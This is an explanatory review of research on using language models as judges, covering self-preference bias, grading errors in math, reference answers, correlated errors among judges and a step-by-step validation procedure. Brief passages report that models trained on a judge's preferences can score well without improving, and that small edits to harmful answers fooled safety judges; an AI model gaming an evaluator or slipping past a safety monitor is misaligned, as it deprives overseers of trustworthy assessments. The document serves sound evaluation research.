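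In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove quality differences before measuring bias. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. Its baseline, from pairs written by other models, was 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest value, −0.229. The bias was statistically significant for 17 of the 20 judges, and nine of those 17 were biased against themselves.

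The baseline counts both answers in each pair as possible picks, so it is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for how decisive a judge is, but not for a general preference for a style that its own answers happen to share. The two scoring models also differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin within which two answers count as equal. Yang and colleagues show that judges treat their own answers differently from others of similar quality, but part of the difference may not be due to who wrote them.

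Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeating this 30 times, and then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the others, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

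Chae and colleagues then added a label saying that a selection was either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. MT-Bench avoids this problem by calling the models Assistant A and Assistant B in its prompts, but a system that asks a model to review "your previous answer" doesn't. A selection from a list gives a judge much less to recognize than several paragraphs of its own prose, so the blind result may not carry over to ordinary chatbot answers.

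The studies agree that raw differences in win rate, such as the 10% and 25% from 2023, greatly overstate what one can attribute to self-preference. Their estimates of the remaining effect differ, and its size and even its direction change with the model and the task. There is no standard correction to subtract from a judge's score for itself. It is safer to use a judge that isn't among the models being compared, or to check its verdicts on its own answers against human votes.

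### Errors in math

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4's grading of math on ten questions. They showed it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 failed a trial if it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It failed 14 of the 20 with the default prompt.

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems itself. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when asked only to solve the problem. As a judge, it compared answers of $115 and $295. It correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct.

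The first remedy was to tell GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, and failures fell to 6 of 20. But the prompt still contained the assistants' answers, which could mislead it. In one case, GPT-4 had to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, but its own solution repeated one assistant's faulty working and arrived at 20. The second remedy was reference-guided grading, in which GPT-4 graded against a solution it had written in a separate call, without seeing the assistants' answers, so it could not copy their mistakes. This left 3 failures out of 20. The sample is small, but the drop from 14 failures to 3 is large.

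In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. MT-Bench uses these references by default, so some of its published scores were based on faulty solutions. Human labelers could also look at a reference solution for such questions. If they saw these same solutions, some of the agreement between GPT-4 and people in math could come from shared errors.

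To measure the effect of the errors, the researchers corrected the 40 references and added 160 questions and solutions written by finance professionals. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human experts, with the finance and MT-Bench questions combined.

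| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's own references helped a little on questions it had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, kappa with its own references was only 0.16, lower than with no reference, although the margins of error for those two values overlap. Human references raised it to 0.83. The other four judges also did much better with human references on the questions they had answered incorrectly. These kappas are not comparable with those for the MT-Bench votes, because every pair here has one right choice, which experts agreed on.

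The 2023 remedy therefore doesn't help a judge that can't solve the question, and it can also increase self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass their own incorrect answers than other models' incorrect answers, especially when they had no reference or used one they had written. If a model makes the same mistake in its answer and its reference, the two will match.

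Having a model draft the reference solutions and a person check them gives most of the benefit of references written by people, at least for questions the model can solve. For other questions, someone has to supply the right answer. The researchers compared human references with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed as correct, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with the confirmed GPT-4o answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

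## When the study justifies using a model judge

The study by Zheng and colleagues has 3,703 citations in an undated entry on AMiner, an index of academic papers, and the current number is probably higher. LMSYS, the team's own organization, used the result almost immediately, adding GPT-4's MT-Bench grades to its leaderboard in June 2023 and describing them as "validated" in the paper. Norman and colleagues list AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which uses prompts from real users, among the benchmarks that later adopted LLM judges.

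Safety researchers cite the study too. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. It cites the study for the known limitations of LLM judges, and gives those limitations as the reason for checking its own judges. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges to rate chatbot answers for bias and toxicity. It cites the study for human-level agreement, but also measures its judges against human ratings.

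### How later papers describe the findings

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated themselves higher than people did, but Zheng and colleagues wrote that they "cannot determine" whether this was self-enhancement, a judge's bias toward its own answers. Several later papers still credit the study with finding this bias. *AgentJudgeBench* (August 2026) lists self-enhancement among the systematic biases the study identified. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as part of the research that has "demonstrated" the bias. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also cites it as evidence that LLM judges favor their own answers, although Siyuan Zhuang and Ion Stoica co-wrote both papers.

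The abstract may have caused the confusion. It lists self-enhancement with position and verbosity bias among the biases examined, but doesn't mention that the result for self-enhancement was inconclusive. Later experiments did find this bias in some models, so the mistake matters mainly to someone who wants to use the 2023 percentages to correct for self-enhancement.

The abstract also gives "over 80% agreement" without saying that this excludes ties, so a paper that copies the number from there will omit that condition. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes the result more carefully, saying that strong judges can approximate human preferences on general chat tasks.

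### The case for relying on it

People are an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other. The study's labelers agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another, so replacing one of them with GPT-4 would not have made the verdicts noticeably less consistent.

Many users also care more about which model is better overall than about single verdicts. Zheng and colleagues found that models' average win rates under LLM judges closely matched those under human judges, for six models on MT-Bench and nine on Chatbot Arena. A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still produce the right win rate if its errors cancel out. This is good evidence that LLM judges can rank models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, although most sensible judges would rank such models correctly.

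Human votes are also slow to collect, and each one cost about 50 cents at the study's rate of pay. A team can afford a few thousand votes once, but not every time it changes a prompt or trains a new version. An LLM judge makes such frequent comparisons possible.

Some of the best later evidence for LLM judges comes from a narrower task, scoring answers against a reference answer. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators and 54 LLM judges score 1,994 answers this way. The average kappa between annotators was 0.80, and 27 of the 54 judges, including several fairly small open models, reached a similar level. The MT-Bench labelers' kappa was only about 0.45 with ties included. Checking an answer against a reference is much better defined than choosing the more helpful of two answers, and both people and models do it more consistently.

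### Chehbouni and colleagues' critique

Chehbouni and colleagues question four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. They quote the 2023 study's phrase "a surrogate for humans" as an example of the first assumption.

They argue that agreement with people shows a judge is valid only if the human judgments are valid. Their example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to test LLM judges. The original annotators were given a definition of fluency and rated it from 1 to 5. Later studies gave their judges other definitions or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, then compared the results with the original ratings. This criticism applies less to MT-Bench, where the labelers and GPT-4 had almost the same instructions. But they gave only one overall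 verdict per comparison, so it is unclear which qualities they agreed on.

On capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges replace the criteria in the prompt with their own interpretation and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. They also note that a judge's explanation can sound plausible without being the real reason for its verdict. This weakens the 2023 study's claim that LLM judges are "explainable".

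Their third objection is the most serious for safety work. Developers now use LLM judges both to produce training data and to test the resulting models, and a model trained on a judge's preferences may score well with that judge without being any better. Judges can also be manipulated: in one study they cite, small changes to harmful answers led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. The 2023 votes don't test for this, because nobody had written the answers to fool GPT-4.

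The objection about cost is weaker, because Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges are generally cheaper than people and object mainly to wider effects such as lost work for annotators and energy use. Their position paper relies on a selective reading of the literature and reports no new experiments. It gives good reasons to validate a judge for each use, but it doesn't show that judges usually fail.

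### What to check before relying on the 80%

The 80% agreement was measured with the GPT-4 of early 2023 as the judge, using a particular prompt and showing it each pair of answers in both orders. Changing only the prompt can make a large difference. Janusko and colleagues had models rate the toxicity of a shopping chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.40 with the human ratings, which is worse than chance. With the full guideline that the annotators had received, it reached 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B went from −0.54 to 0.64, partly because it had used the scale backwards with the short rubric. Reversing those scores was enough to raise alpha to 0.39. The longer guideline had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalization, so a more detailed prompt isn't always better.

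The human votes in the 2023 study measured preference. JudgeBench is the closest test of how well a model judges correctness. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can tell little from their style about which is correct.

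With the same prompt and scoring, GPT-4o matched 79.5% of the human preferences on MT-Bench but picked the correct answer in only 56.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 69.0% to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues call GPT-4o's result slightly better than random guessing, which is a little harsh because they counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders. A judge that flipped a coin each time would do that in 25% of pairs.

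Many newer judges do much better, but MT-Bench is a poor guide to which ones. The table shows Cohen's kappa for six of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.39 | 0.27 |

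Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o score about the same on MT-Bench, although GPT-5.4 is far better at recognizing correct answers. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including GPT-5.4, so those models may do better in normal use.

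An easy first check is to test whether the judge can answer the questions itself. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. But passing this check isn't enough. In coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems and judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

Model judges also need separate testing on safety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of answer pairs. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, but 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Disputed labels in the safety set may explain part of the gap.

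Taking a majority vote of the three judges didn't help, and gave 68% on the safety pairs. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three, the result is about 1.4. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore no substitute for comparing them with people.

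Evidence from chat may not carry over to other kinds of output. In *AgentJudgeBench*, six judges scored models' plans for using software tools. On the hardest requests, with no reference answer, all six had an "alignment" of 77% to 82% with a program's scores, regardless of the judge's size. These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 2023 figure because alignment gives partial credit for close scores, so a judge can reach 80% with far fewer exact matches.

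The original validation was also in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Eight of them did not compare the judge with human or other trusted labels. One group translated MT-Bench into Arabic and kept the LLM judge without testing it again in Arabic. Another built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' consistency was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts) of about 0.3, and was worst in languages with little training data.

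A team comparing two close versions of a chatbot should use the 70% agreement with people that GPT-4 reached on evenly matched models as its starting estimate, rather than 85%. Even 85% agreement would not guarantee that the judge ranks the two versions correctly.

### How a judge with 85% agreement can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, people compare models A and B on 1,000 pairs of answers, without ties, and prefer A in 520 (52%). The judge makes the wrong choice in 18% of the pairs where people prefer A and 12% of those where they prefer B.

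| | People prefer A | People prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 426 | 58 | 484 |
| Judge picks B | 94 | 422 | 516 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 848 of the 1,000 pairs, or 85%. But it reverses 94 of A's wins and only 58 of its losses, so A ends up with 48% and loses. If the judge had reversed 15% of A's wins and 15% of its losses, A would have lost 78 wins and gained 72. That would have left A with 51%, and the ranking would have stayed the same.

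The agreement rate is the same in both cases because it counts errors regardless of which model they favor. A's win rate would be 37% if all 150 errors went against it and 67% if they all went in its favor. A judge with 85% agreement is therefore certain to pick the right winner only if people prefer that model in more than 65% of pairs. In closer contests, the result depends on how evenly the errors are split between the two models. A judge that prefers longer answers, or its own, could easily make more errors in one model's favor.

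More verdicts from the same judge won't solve the problem. They would only make the estimate of 48% more precise. Human votes can help, because they show how often the judge errs on each side. If *a* is the error rate on pairs that A should win, *b* the error rate on pairs that B should win, and *q* the share that the judge gives to A, then A's true share is

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this is (0.484 − 0.12) / 0.70 = 0.52. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *a* and *b*. With 400 human votes, about 200 for each model, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about five points, too wide to distinguish 52% from 48%. When the difference between two models is that small, a few hundred votes are too few to determine which one people prefer, with or without an LLM judge.

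### How to run a fresh validation

Two checklists from 2026 cover most of what a new validation needs. Norman and colleagues propose a short technical protocol: reporting a chance-corrected measure, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the runs, using at least two benchmarks, and checking consistent judges for position bias. The protocol isn't enough by itself, because a team could complete it on public data without collecting any votes on its own task. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues offer 45 questions about the purpose, criteria, design and reporting of an evaluation. These questions are better for finding a vague goal or a poorly chosen sample, but the user must still decide how much agreement is enough.

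Combining these checklists with the lessons of the MT-Bench votes gives the following procedure:

1. Define the quality to be judged and how people will use the result. Give the annotators and the judge the same instructions.
2. Sample answers from the actual task, in every language that matters, and include difficult cases. If the goal is to compare two similar models, use answers from those models.
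3. Have at least three people judge each item independently, before they see the LLM judge's verdict.
4. Use one part of the sample to choose the model and prompt, and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise, the agreement rate will partly reflect tuning to those particular items.
5. Run the judge in both orders if it compares pairs, and at least three times with caching turned off, so that each run produces a new verdict.
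6. Report agreement with and without ties, the number of cases behind each figure, and kappa on the same cases. Compare the judge with each person separately, and compare people with each other in the same way.
7. Break the results down by model, task and language, and count the errors in each direction.
8. Record the model version, date and prompt, and repeat the test when any part of the judge changes.

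Meguimtsop and colleagues followed much of this procedure for SciIntBench. They collected 21,600 responses from 16 models to legitimate requests and to requests for misconduct, which ranged from open to carefully disguised. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 classified each response, mainly by whether the model had complied or refused. Three people independently judged a sample of 1,000 responses chosen to represent the different groups.

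Kappa with the human consensus was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude, within the range of 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people. A judge has a slight advantage when it is compared with a consensus rather than with one person, but kappa between each judge and each annotator was also high, from 0.804 to 0.922. The researchers also checked whether the judges favored models from their own companies. GPT-5.5 counted refusals by OpenAI's models about one percentage point more often than Claude did, which is small compared with the differences the benchmark reports.

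At 50 cents a vote, the 3,000 human judgments would have cost about $1,500, although that rate may be too low for reading long responses. The judgments gave the researchers direct evidence that their model judges can tell a refusal from compliance in this setting. The researchers' main finding is that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most disguised requests, but the kappa of 0.857 covers all types of request together. A separate kappa for the disguised requests would be the most useful addition, because compliance may be hardest to recognize there.
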